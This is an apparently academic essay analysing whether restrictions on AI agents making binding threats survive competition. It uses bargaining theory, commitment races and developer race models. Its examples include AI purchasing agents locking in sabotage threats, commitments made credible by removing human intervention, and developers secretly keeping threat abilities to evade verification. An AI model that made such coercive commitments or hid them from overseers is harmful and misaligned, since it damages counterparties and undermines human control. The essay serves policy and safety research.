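# Whether Restrictions on AI Threat-Making Survive Competition among Developers and States

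## What a restriction on AI threats is and what its survival would mean

A restriction on AI threats is a design choice, company rule, law or treaty that stops an AI agent from binding itself to harm another party unless that party gives way. AI agents are programs that act for a person or organisation with little supervision, and they are beginning to deal with one another directly. Suppose two electronics companies need chips from the same factory, and each sends an AI purchasing agent to negotiate how to split next year's output. One company's agent can lock in an instruction that nobody, including its owner, can cancel. If the rival refuses to cede two thirds of the chips, the agent will spend $1 million on attack ads and on buying up the freight capacity the rival needs for its spring product launch. The rival's agent came from a developer that made such instructions impossible. The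 first company would prefer not to spend the money, but once the rival's agent can see that the instruction is locked, it has to choose between fewer chips and a ruined launch, and it may well take fewer chips.

The second agent's developer may have had good reasons for the restriction. Carrying out threats wastes money, and software that routinely extorts other software would leave most people worse off. But the restriction denied the developer's customer a bargaining tactic that the other side could use. The main policy questions are whether rivals exploit a developer or country that accepts such a restriction alone, and whether the restriction can last without coordination, regulation or a treaty.

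### Threats and commitments

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes two things that people ordinarily call threats. One is a statement of what the speaker would do anyway, as when a firm says it will cut its price if a competitor does. The other announces an act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, either before or after the other side chooses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example of the second kind, in which Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he leaves the local market. The ads are of no use to Alice except to influence Bob. A threat in this sense is a conditional statement that the speaker will harm the other side unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would also leave the speaker worse off.

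This leaves out much hard bargaining. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller faces a final offer, but if she refuses it, she still has her house. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails. The chip company's sabotage is different because it leaves the other company worse off than if the talks had simply failed.

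The line is blurry in practice. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion pays, defines extortion against a "default option", roughly what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility, and acknowledges that this notion is vague. By this standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion, since a pure egoist would not have helped. Or suppose the first chip company also supplies the second with screens, and says it will stop deliveries unless it gets its way on the chips. Whether this is a threat depends on whether it would have stopped delivering anyway, which an outsider may be unable to know. Two developers writing restrictions could easily draw the line in different places.

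A threat also has a weakness. Once the second company refuses, spending the $1 million gains the first company nothing, so an agent that is free to reconsider will keep the money. A clever opponent will foresee this and refuse. The threatener therefore needs a commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to take, or not take, some future action, and calls it credible when adversaries believe it. A binding threat is then one that the agent has credibly committed to carry out. Schelling noticed that the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely it is to have to.

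A threat-incapable agent is designed so that it cannot make binding threats. It may still be able to bluff, as a person without a gun can claim to have one.

### Why software may commit better than people

People have always had trouble binding themselves. They can stake their reputation, but only if someone is watching. They can sign a contract with a third party, but the other side may be able to buy them out of it. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, and the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. Schelling thought one of the better devices was a bargaining agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see the instructions and see that they are fixed, and some software fits this description fairly well.

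One way to make a binding commitment is through readable code. *Conditional Recall (2025)* traces the idea to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 described games in which each player commits to a program and inspects the other's program before play. A player could submit a program that cooperates only with programs bound to do the same, but the method also allows programs that punish refusal. Another way is a smart contract, which is code on a blockchain that holds deposits and pays them out by preset rules. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games (2025)* explains that nobody can change such a contract once it is deployed, so its owner can commit to a plan that depends on what others do. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments? (2023)* shows how this can go wrong even in an ordinary sale. Under one contract design, the seller can threaten not to send the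 goods, pushing the buyer to raise a false dispute and lose its deposit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a third way in its April 2026 research agenda. An AI could delegate a task to a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit.

*Conditional Recall* notes, however, that inspection fails when a player can hide part of its code or change it afterwards. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, thinks advanced AI may be as opaque as a human brain, in which case seeing its code would reveal little about what it will do. Even a transparent agent could have rigged something in its surroundings before it was inspected. She also argues that promises are easier to commit to than threats, because both parties to a promise want it checked, whereas the target of a threat gains by not listening, and a kidnapper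 can't get an enforceable contract that obliges him to kill the hostage.

But Leskelä makes an exception for crude automatic devices, which work well for destructive threats even though they could not represent a complicated trade. This seems to be the case that matters most. The chip company needs only a locked payment with a simple trigger, and a target who can see the lock. It does not have to prove anything about its agent's inner workings. The opacity of modern AI therefore protects against threats less than it first appears to.

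The same devices are dangerous to their owners. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. They point out that some commitments are believable only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives owners a reason to remove humans from the process. Both sides can also lock themselves in at once. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, and each learns of the other's demand only after its own is fixed. Bargaining then fails, and any threats behind the demands take effect. A restriction could therefore be good for everybody even if each party would individually rather not be bound by it.

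### Making threats, resisting them and punishing afterwards

An agent that cannot make threats need not be a pushover, because a designer can withhold the ability to threaten and still grant the ability to resist pressure.

An agent can resist threats without being able to make them. It can refuse, walk away, or follow a fixed policy of never giving in. Schelling's examples of resistance often work by removing the target's power to comply, as with trucks that carry a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm or lock. He also describes tariff negotiators whose instructions allow them to discuss only the goods on the agenda, so they cannot bargain in response to a threat about another tariff. A purchasing agent could be limited in the same way. If it has authority over chips but no authority to trade them for the safety of the launch, the sabotage instruction would be less effective.

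Timing seriously limits this defense, because a target has to make clear that it won't give in before the other side commits. If the first company has already locked the payment, refusal triggers the sabotage. It also isn't clear which side would commit first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents with visible code that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee refusal and not make the threat, or it might verifiably commit to following through, and the target, foreseeing that, would give in. The essay finds these outcomes about equally plausible. So an agent that can't make threats can be good at resisting them, but it won't necessarily be.

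Punishment after the fact is harder to classify. The same essay starts from a case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, then she risks $2,500 instead of $500 for the same $1,000 gain. This makes the threat much less attractive.

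Bob's button deters Alice because she knows about it in advance, and using it would cost Bob money, so it is itself a binding threat in form. A developer that bans every conditional harm therefore bans such buttons too, and removes some of the agent's protection. Exempting retaliation keeps that protection, but an aggressive agent can then claim that it is owed what it demands and that the harm is punishment for withholding it. A developer could instead bar the agent from retaliating but have it keep good records, leaving its owner to sue, complain to a regulator or take their business elsewhere. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that legal prosecution and similar means of retaliation may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in human society. If so, how well this option works will depend on how well the courts work.

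### Who could adopt a restriction, and against whom

A lone adopter is a developer, user or state that accepts the restriction while its rivals do not. The three face different rivals.

A developer adopts a restriction by shipping agents that cannot make binding threats. It competes with other developers and takes no part in its customers' negotiations, so any loss comes from customers who do worse with its product and switch to another. A customer, such as the second chip company, may adopt a restriction by choosing a restricted agent or switching the ability off. Its rival is the firm it is negotiating with, so any loss comes immediately, in the contract it signs. Customers can also get around a developer's restriction. An owner who can't get an agent to bind itself may deploy a smart contract separately and use the agent only to tell the other side about it. A restriction in the model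 would not stop this unless the model also refused to pass on the message.

A state can forbid AI agents that make threats in its territory or keep them out of its own diplomacy and armed forces. Its rivals are other states and the companies operating under their laws. A national law would do a lot to protect domestic developers from one another, but it would not protect them from foreign agents that remain free to threaten. States also have trouble convincing each other that a restriction is real. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes costly signals, which can convey a government's intentions, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A published policy against threats shows intention. An agent that cannot bind itself to carry out a threat is closer to a foreclosure guarantee, if outsiders can confirm that limitation.

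### Three tests of survival

A restriction could fail under competition in three ways, and each gives a test.

The exploitation test is whether a lone adopter gets a worse outcome than it would have had without the restriction, because rivals use threats against it. If the sabotage threat would have worked equally well on an agent free to make threats of its own, the restriction did not cause the second company's loss. Schelling describes a worrying parallel, a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose oaths are absolutely binding. The members have the advantage because everyone knows that the others are only bargaining. The parallel is partial because his oaths were about prices, and a threat-incapable agent may still be able to bind itself on price. How much the adopter loses depends on payoffs that bargaining models can quantify.

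Adopters may also be tempted to drop the restriction even if nobody exploits them. A company that resists threats well might still see that it could get better terms by making some. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats measures against extortion as a public good. It argues that threats destroy value on average, so most agents gain when threats become harder to make, but each would prefer that others bear the burden. The argument assumes that an agent doesn't know whether it will mostly make threats or mostly receive them. An agent confident that it will only ever make them has no such reason to hold back, which suggests that the strongest developers and states will be the most tempted. The temptation is also greater without verification, the means by which outsiders check that a restriction is in place and kept, because an adopter could then drop the restriction secretly and keep the credit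 for it.

The displacement test is about the whole population of agents. Even if every adopter keeps its word, customers might move to agents that win better contracts, until restricted agents handle a small share of negotiations. Customers could also move the other way, because buyers may refuse to deal with an agent known to commit in advance to sabotage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that a reputation for threats hurts the threatener in most settings. A restriction can pass one test and fail another. For example, a national law might bind every domestic firm for decades while foreign agents take most of the market.

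No one has observed a general ban on AI threats under competition, so all the evidence on these tests is indirect. Models of bargaining and of races between developers can isolate a mechanism, but they omit a lot. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, for instance, assumes that every commitment is fully credible, considers two agents at a time, and sets aside the developers' strategic choices, which are at issue here. Experiments with people show how those who can threaten treat those who can't, but only for small stakes and over short periods. Experiments with AI agents are closer to the situation in question. In *Inter-Agent Influence (2026)*, the share of transcripts containing conditional threats ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model, though a threat in a transcript need not bind anyone. Technical work on protective designs and on verification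 is more informative about whether a restriction could work than about whether anyone would keep it.

The historical record, by contrast, covers real restrictions under real rivalry, but none of them governed what an AI agent may commit itself to do. AI developers have made voluntary promises and then faced competitors who made none. States have signed arms control treaties and accepted a legal ban on threatening force. Commercial law forbids coercion and bribery among firms that might profit from both, but courts and police enforce it, and rival states have no such authority above them.

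## What bargaining theory says a lone adopter loses

The second chip company's loss depends on what each side faces if the talks fail. The mathematician John Nash built his theory of bargaining around this fallback, so it can be used to calculate the loss.

### Nash's theory, with and without threats

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He proposed that no other deal should leave both people better off than the one they reach, that two people in identical positions should do equally well, and that removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal. He showed that only one rule meets these conditions, which is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. In his example, Bill and Jack barter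 items such as a book, a ball, a pen and a knife. The best swap gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each in his own units of satisfaction, for a product of 60. When money can change hands, the rule gives both sides the same profit over the disagreement point.

That paper covered only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, which rules out threats. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce 2007) describes the extension as a two-stage game. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two choices together fix the disagreement point. The sides then split the gains by the 1950 rule. They always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat, but a threat that would hurt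 the target more than the threatener still moves the split in the threatener's favour.

The theory assumes that players have strong powers of commitment. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, point out that players in this kind of game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Human negotiators seldom can, but an AI purchasing agent with a locked payment comes much closer. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, notes that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, although Nash's model requires it. A developer that ships agents incapable of making threats is choosing in advance, for all its customers, not to commit to them.

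Nash also used the word "threat" for anything a side would do after talks fail, including things it would have done anyway. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. Without a deal, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 together if the first vendor had the beach to himself and paid the second $160 to work at the airport, leaving each $140 better off. The "threat" here is ordinary competition, which a restriction on binding threats would not affect.

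### Dividing 100

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Either might be free to commit to an attack that would leave the victim 30 worse off and the attacker 10 worse off.

If neither can threaten, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and they split the money 50 to 50.

If only B can threaten, failed talks would leave A with −30 and B with −10. An agreement is now worth 140 to the pair, the 100 on the table plus the 40 of damage they avoid. Each side gets 70 more than it would if talks failed, so A ends up with 40 and B with 60. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives a shortcut: each side gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference in threat power. A would be 20 worse off than B if talks failed, so A gets 10 less than half.

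If both can threaten, each would suffer an attack and pay to launch one if they failed to agree, so the disagreement point is (−40, −40). The two payoffs are equal again, and the split returns to 50 to 50. Neither agent would gain by dropping its own threat, since its share would fall back to 40.

So far, mutual threat-making costs nothing, because in Nash's theory the talks never fail. Now let p be the probability that they do fail when both sides have made binding threats. Each agent gets 50 with probability 1 − p and −40 with probability p, which comes to 50 − 90p. Assume for the moment that a threat against a restricted agent never ends in breakdown, because the restricted agent gives way. The choice of whether to adopt the restriction then looks like this:

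| | B restricted | B free to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricted** | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| **A free to threaten** | A 60, B 40 | each 50 − 90p |

When p is 5%, two threatening agents each expect 45.5, which is less than the 50 they would get if both accepted the restriction but more than the 40 a lone adopter gets. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by keeping its threats whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. A lone adopter gets 5.5 less than it would have without the restriction, so it fails the exploitation test.

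When p is 20%, two threatening agents expect 32 each, less than the 40 a lone adopter gets. The game is now Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who swerves alone is humiliated but avoids a crash. The game becomes Chicken when 50 − 90p falls below 40, which happens when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Above that point, a lone adopter gets less than its rival and less than it would under mutual restraint, but more than it would if it also made threats.

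Mutual restraint isn't stable on either side of the threshold, because when both agents start at 50, one that drops the restriction moves up to 60. Under these assumptions, self-interest can't keep two companies that meet only once to a general restriction, however destructive breakdowns are. Repeated dealings can change this if there is some way to detect who has dropped the restriction.

The threshold also matters for the displacement test. In a large population of agents who meet in random pairs, with customers gradually moving to whichever kind does better, threatening agents always do better when p is below 1/9, and restricted agents disappear. Above 1/9, threatening agents do well when they are scarce and badly when they often meet each other, and the population settles where a fraction 1/(9p) of agents make threats. That fraction is five in nine at p = 20% and two in nine at p = 50%,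 where most of the market uses restricted agents without being required to. This assumes that customers notice the losses from breakdowns and blame the agent for them. If they mainly hear about the good contracts, threatening agents will spread further.

Without breakdown, a restriction could never help its adopter. Under one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, giving a player an additional option cannot lower what the player receives, so taking an option away cannot raise it. They defend the axiom as natural for an arbitrator, who has reason not to punish players for having more options, but note that it fails in games without binding agreements. The case for adopting a restriction alone therefore depends on p, or on other agents behaving differently towards an adopter.

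### What changes if the assumptions fail

The 40 to 60 split assumes that A gives way. Suppose A has instead committed, in a way that B can see, to bargain as though threats did not exist. B gets 50 if it makes no threat and −10 if it locks one in and A refuses. B therefore does better by not threatening, and A gets its 50 back even though it can't make threats itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the public US policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. Announcing such a policy gives the target another reason not to give in, because it would lose credibility by doing so.

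Always refusing can be the better policy even if some rivals attack anyway. A target that gives way to every rival gets 40 each time. One that always refuses gets 50 from rivals that back off and −30 from rivals that attack, so refusing is better as long as fewer than one rival in eight attacks. B gains 10 from a threat if A gives way and loses 60 if A refuses, so B should not commit itself to a threat if it thinks the chance of refusal is above one in seven.

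This weakens the claim that mutual restraint is never stable. If threats against restricted agents end in breakdown more than one time in seven, an agent loses by dropping its restriction while the other side keeps its own. Stubborn adopters therefore make threats less attractive to careful rivals, but the breakdowns hurt them more when a rival threatens regardless. At a breakdown rate of exactly one in seven, a lone adopter expects 30 instead of 40, and p must exceed 2/9 rather than 1/9 for adopting alone to beat joining in. Getting an agent to refuse visibly and early enough is a design problem, as it is with surrogate goals and conditional restraint.

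Carrying out the threat may also cost B more or less than 10. The lone adopter loses half the difference between the harm to the victim and the cost to the attacker. If the attack cost B 20, A would lose only 5 and the threshold for p would fall from 11% to 5%. If it cost B 30, B would gain nothing by threatening. If it cost B nothing, A would lose 15 and the threshold would rise to about 19%, which is a concern if software makes sabotage cheap. If both the harm and the cost were ten times larger, A would have to hand over the entire 100 and find another 50 from elsewhere. An adopter that loses little from a restriction in disputes over chip contracts could therefore face ruinous losses where rivals can threaten something much larger than the matter under negotiation.

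Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the effect of penalties with a more realistic model, in which a large number of people cannot produce anything unless a regulator approves. The regulator's power to refuse without good reason is worth 25% of total output in bribes. If refusing carries an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the bribes fall to about 6% of total output. A penalty can therefore greatly reduce the bribes even if it is too small to make the threat unprofitable.

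Nash's assumption that each side is fully informed about the other is harder to relax, because uncertainty can help either side. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. The last two exploit the victim's uncertainty, so an agent that cannot bind itself might still get something by seeming unpredictable. A restriction that covers only binding threats would miss this.

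Abreu and Pearce study bargaining in which each player has a small probability of being a stubborn type that never departs from a fixed strategy. Rational players imitate stubborn ones, and the result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. As stubborn types become rare, a player can secure roughly what Nash's threat theory would give her if she demands that amount and carries out the threat while she waits. In a simpler model that they build on, agreement usually comes with almost no delay when stubborn types are rare, so private information doesn't by itself imply a high p. However, stubbornness may not be rare among AI agents. A developer could ship the same fixed bargaining policy to a million customers, and the assumption behind the quick agreements would then no longer hold.

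Third parties also change the payoffs. If B loses more than 10 in business with others who hear about a threat, B has no reason to threaten a restricted agent, and mutual restraint is stable even in a single round. A loss of 5 would not be enough for that, but it would halve the threshold for p to 1/18. Observers also make giving in worse for the target, since a target that gives in once invites others to try. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a possible "threat auction", in which several extortionists target the same victim and outbid each other with larger threats. The victim can't satisfy all of them, so some may carry out their threats. The essay tentatively doubts that this would work well for the extortionists, because a victim who faces many of them has more reason to refuse everyone. An audience can also encourage threats, as when a gang gains respect for following through.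 For two companies negotiating in a market where both need other suppliers, an audience seems more likely to discourage threats. A private dispute between agents whose owners are hard to identify may have no audience at all.

### Reasons to expect breakdown

Everything above depends heavily on p, and no one has measured it for AI agents with binding threats. The main argument that p would be high comes from Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first controls the behaviour of whoever commits later, just as the driver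 who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins in Chicken.

Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, before it learns what the other has committed to. Both would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but an agent that does so risks having to adapt to the other's commitment. If both commit at once, they can end up like two drivers in a game of Chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment and crash. Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI may fail to avoid this, because the pressure to commit early may lead it to choose before it is wise enough to choose well. He describes his claims as weakly held.

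In his most concrete example, neither side is an aggressor. Two AIs each decide to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but one counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule for dividing gains. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war. A restriction that exempts punishment would not prevent this. The example is less worrying when money can change hands, because Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions then coincide. Two agents dividing 100 in cash would agree on the split once they agreed on the disagreement point, but they could still argue about that point, for instance over whether an announced cut-off of supplies was a threat or something the supplier would have done anyway.

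The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, June 2026) models the race more generally. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, compete for a resource. Each will eventually commit to a program, meaning a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Until they know each other's programs, either agent can partly commit itself, open or close channels for learning the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Once they know each other's programs, they state their demands. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise, both follow their fallback policies, which may include attack.

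The programs can be flexible. Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would concede, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. This should make breakdown less likely than with two rigid demands. But the agents still have to choose their programs under uncertainty about each other. DiGiovanni describes a case in which Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might use the delay to lock in a high demand, so she stops listening to show him that he would gain nothing by locking it in. Bob may reason the same way, in which case both commit without listening to each other.

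DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best response to what the other actually does, so they may be wrong about each other. In the worked example with p at 50%, making threats is the better choice as long as the chance that the other agent will threaten is below two in nine. Two agents that each put this chance at 10% will both lock in threats, and each can then expect 5 instead of the 50 that mutual restraint would have given it. Wrong beliefs lead more pairs of agents to threaten each other and also make it more likely that the demands behind those threats are incompatible.

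The model shows how breakdown could happen but gives no estimate of how often. Some formal results point the other way. In Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, two players make simultaneous demands and then decide whether to stick to them or accept the other's offer at some cost, which they learn only after making their demands. If the cost is the same for both, disagreement never occurs in equilibrium. Miettinen and Perea (2015) find that when bargainers take turns making offers and can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share, the player who moves second has the advantage. Moving early is therefore not always rewarded, though their players commit simultaneously each round and so can't race in Kokotajlo's sense. Agents may also choose how much risk to run. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player picks a level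 of toughness, more toughness always brings some risk of breakdown, and the players settle on an even split. An agent that understood this risk might make milder threats.

These results all assume equilibrium, an assumption DiGiovanni drops. They probably apply better to agents that have dealt with many similar opponents, or whose developers have tested them against each other, than to new systems meeting for the first time over something important. Software that let agents reopen incompatible demands would also lower p, and DiGiovanni's examples of commitment technology include such a renegotiation layer.

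Kokotajlo himself raises a more basic objection: threats, submission to threats and costly fights are rather rare among people today, so why expect AIs to be different? He gives five answers. An AI could take on a devastating commitment by altering its code. It could make the commitment credible more easily than a person could. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people. Reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because they may not expect to meet many other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly fights, especially under anarchy.

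Not all of these are reasons to expect a high p. Better credibility makes threats more common, but it also gives targets more reason to give in, and a threat that the target obeys does no damage. Weaker retaliation and weaker reputation mostly help an aggressor facing someone who cannot threaten back. That is bad for a lone adopter, but it is little evidence of how often two threatening agents end up in a fight. Easy, devastating commitments seem the most relevant to p, especially when agents make them before they can see each other's.

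The objection is weaker than it looks for a different reason. People observe how often fights happen overall, whereas p is how often talks fail once both sides have made binding threats. If threats are rare, fights will be rare even if p is high. In the population described earlier, the share of all encounters that end in a fight is 1/(81p), which falls as p rises. At p = 1/9, every agent makes threats and 11% of encounters end in fights. At p = 50%, the figure is about 2.5%, because the higher risk has led most agents to give up threats. A peaceful society could therefore be one in which mutual threats are very dangerous, or one in which courts and reputations make threats unprofitable. Researchers can tell these cases apart in a laboratory by giving both sides the means to harm each other and counting how often they use it, as in the trucking game, where players can block each other's road.

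## Models of competition among developers and states over time

Two companies that deal with each other only once have no self-interested reason to keep to a general restriction on threats. But most companies, and nearly all states, expect to deal with each other again, so a company that makes a threat this year may suffer for it next year. Whether that prospect deters it depends on how soon others find out and what they can do about it.

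### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Suppose the two agents from the worked example divide 100 in every round, with no known last round. The chance that talks fail when both sides have made binding threats, p, is 5%. Both start out restrained. If either makes a threat, the other drops its restraint as soon as it finds out, and both make binding threats from then on. Each company has a discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. δ also accounts for the chance that the two never meet again.

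Restraint pays 50 a round, or 50/(1 − δ) in total. A breach that the other side sees after one round pays 60 once and 45.5 in every later round, which comes to 60 + 45.5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, restraint is at least as good when

50 ≥ 60(1 − δ) + 45.5δ

This simplifies to δ ≥ 10/14.5, or about 0.69. If the breach takes five rounds to come out, the company that broke the norm collects 60 five times before anything happens to it, and the condition becomes

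50 ≥ 60(1 − δ⁵) + 45.5δ⁵

δ⁵ must now reach 10/14.5, so δ must be at least 0.93. With a delay of ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.96. A breach gains 10 extra in each round while hidden and loses only 4.5 a round once discovered, so a fairly short delay removes most of the deterrent.

If the companies negotiate once a year and discount the future at 10% a year, δ is about 0.91. Restraint then survives a three-year delay in detection but not a four-year one. If there is also a one-in-four chance each year that the two stop dealing with each other, δ falls to 0.68, and restraint fails even with immediate detection.

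Slow detection therefore breaks the norm. A binding threat works only if the target can see it, so the target always knows at once. For two companies that deal with each other every year, the natural assumption is a detection delay of one round. Detection is slower when a company threatens a different counterparty each time. Everyone else then has to hear about it from the victims, and a victim that gave way has a reason to keep quiet, because others may threaten it too. A developer can also breach a restriction long before anyone makes a threat, by secretly keeping the ability in reserve. A norm that holds among a few regular partners could easily fail in a large market of agents whose owners are hard to identify.

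A company that keeps the ability in reserve can also wait for a round that matters more. If one deal is worth ten times the usual amount, breaking the norm gains 100 at once, while the later losses are still 4.5 a round. For the norm to hold, δ then has to be about 0.96, even if everyone notices the breach immediately. This is probably closer to the position of rival states, whose ordinary disputes are small compared with the few they care most about.

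### The trouble with punishing threats by making threats

In this arrangement, the penalty for making threats is that everyone starts making them. At p = 5%, the victim does better by carrying out this penalty, since it gets 45.5 by threatening back and 40 by giving way. Announcing the policy in advance is not a threat in the strict sense, because the victim would threaten back anyway.

At p = 20% the game is Chicken, so the victim does better to give way than to threaten back, and a rival that foresees this has little reason to fear retaliation. The penalty stops being believable once p passes 1/9, and above that point mutual threats also do the most damage. At exactly 1/9 the required discount factor is 0.5, the lowest this kind of penalty allows.

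Permanent punishment is also a poor response to a mistake, because if one company wrongly concludes that the other has broken the norm, both lose 4.5 a round forever. A limited penalty can deter violations if the companies are patient enough. At δ = 0.9, the offender loses about 11 in present value from three rounds of mutual threats, which outweighs the 10 it gains by breaking the norm. It loses less than 8 from two rounds, so a penalty that short would not deter it.

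An agent that cannot make threats cannot take part in any of this. Its owner would have to switch to another agent, or its developer would have to ship an update that restores the ability. But if the developer can do that, it has not given up very much, and outsiders have less reason to believe in the restriction. A restriction that works better as a guarantee therefore works worse as one side of a bargain that either side may cancel.

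The victim could instead refuse to deal with the offender for a while, which even an agent that cannot make threats can do. The offender loses 50 from one round without a deal, which outweighs the gain from a breach if δ is above 0.2. The victim also loses 50 unless it has someone else to deal with, and the offender can lock in another threat in the meantime. This penalty works much better in a market with many suppliers than between two companies that need the same factory.

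### Races between developers

The repeated game assumes that no single round decides the outcome, whereas models of AI races assume that whoever finishes first takes most of what is at stake. The race models are about safety precautions and do not mention threats, but a restriction on threats resembles a precaution because a developer can give it up to get ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing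 safety does.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, where e is enmity. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

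More knowledge makes disaster more likely in the race. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster is 67% whether each team knows only its own capability or all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader is cautious only if it is well ahead, and a close runner-up pushes it to take risks. This is consistent with the repeated game, in which companies need to know each other's conduct, because the harm in the race comes from knowing each other's capabilities. A scheme for checking restrictions on threats would ideally show that an agent cannot bind itself to a threat and reveal little about the agent's other capabilities.

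The race model assumes that the winner suffers from its own disaster, which stops teams from abandoning safety altogether. Threats are harder to contain because most of the harm falls on the other party. When an AI agent attacks someone's product launch, its developer is affected only through its customers, who pay for the attack and sometimes face an agent that threatens back. If this gives developers only a weak incentive to keep their agents safe, they will cut safety further than the model's formula suggests. However, a developer of negotiating agents can come second and still have a business, which reduces the reward for cutting corners.

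### Voluntary commitments with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether developers could contain a race by making agreements among themselves. In their evolutionary model, each company occasionally compares its results with another's and tends to copy the more successful company's strategy, rather than working out the best one.

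Pairs of companies race through an average of 100 rounds of development. In each round, a company can take precautions, which cost 1, and move at speed 1, or skip them and move at speed 1.5. The two companies share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish gets a prize of 10,000. If the winner skipped precautions, it loses everything with a probability that rises the more often it skipped them.

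Without any agreement, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Two reckless companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, so when that chance is below 1/3, the pair does better by being reckless, and companies learn to be reckless. When it is above about 78%, the pair does better by being careful, and companies learn to be careful. Between these values, companies face a dilemma because both would do better by being careful, but recklessness spreads.

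Han and colleagues then let companies promise each other to take precautions before a race starts. The promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and a company that breaks it can lose speed as a penalty imposed by the other company or an outside institution. In much of the dilemma zone, the companies that come to dominate make the promise, keep it with anyone else who makes it, punish cheats, and skip precautions against everyone who refuses. Companies that always take precautions, with or without a promise from the other side, dominate only when the chance of disaster is high.

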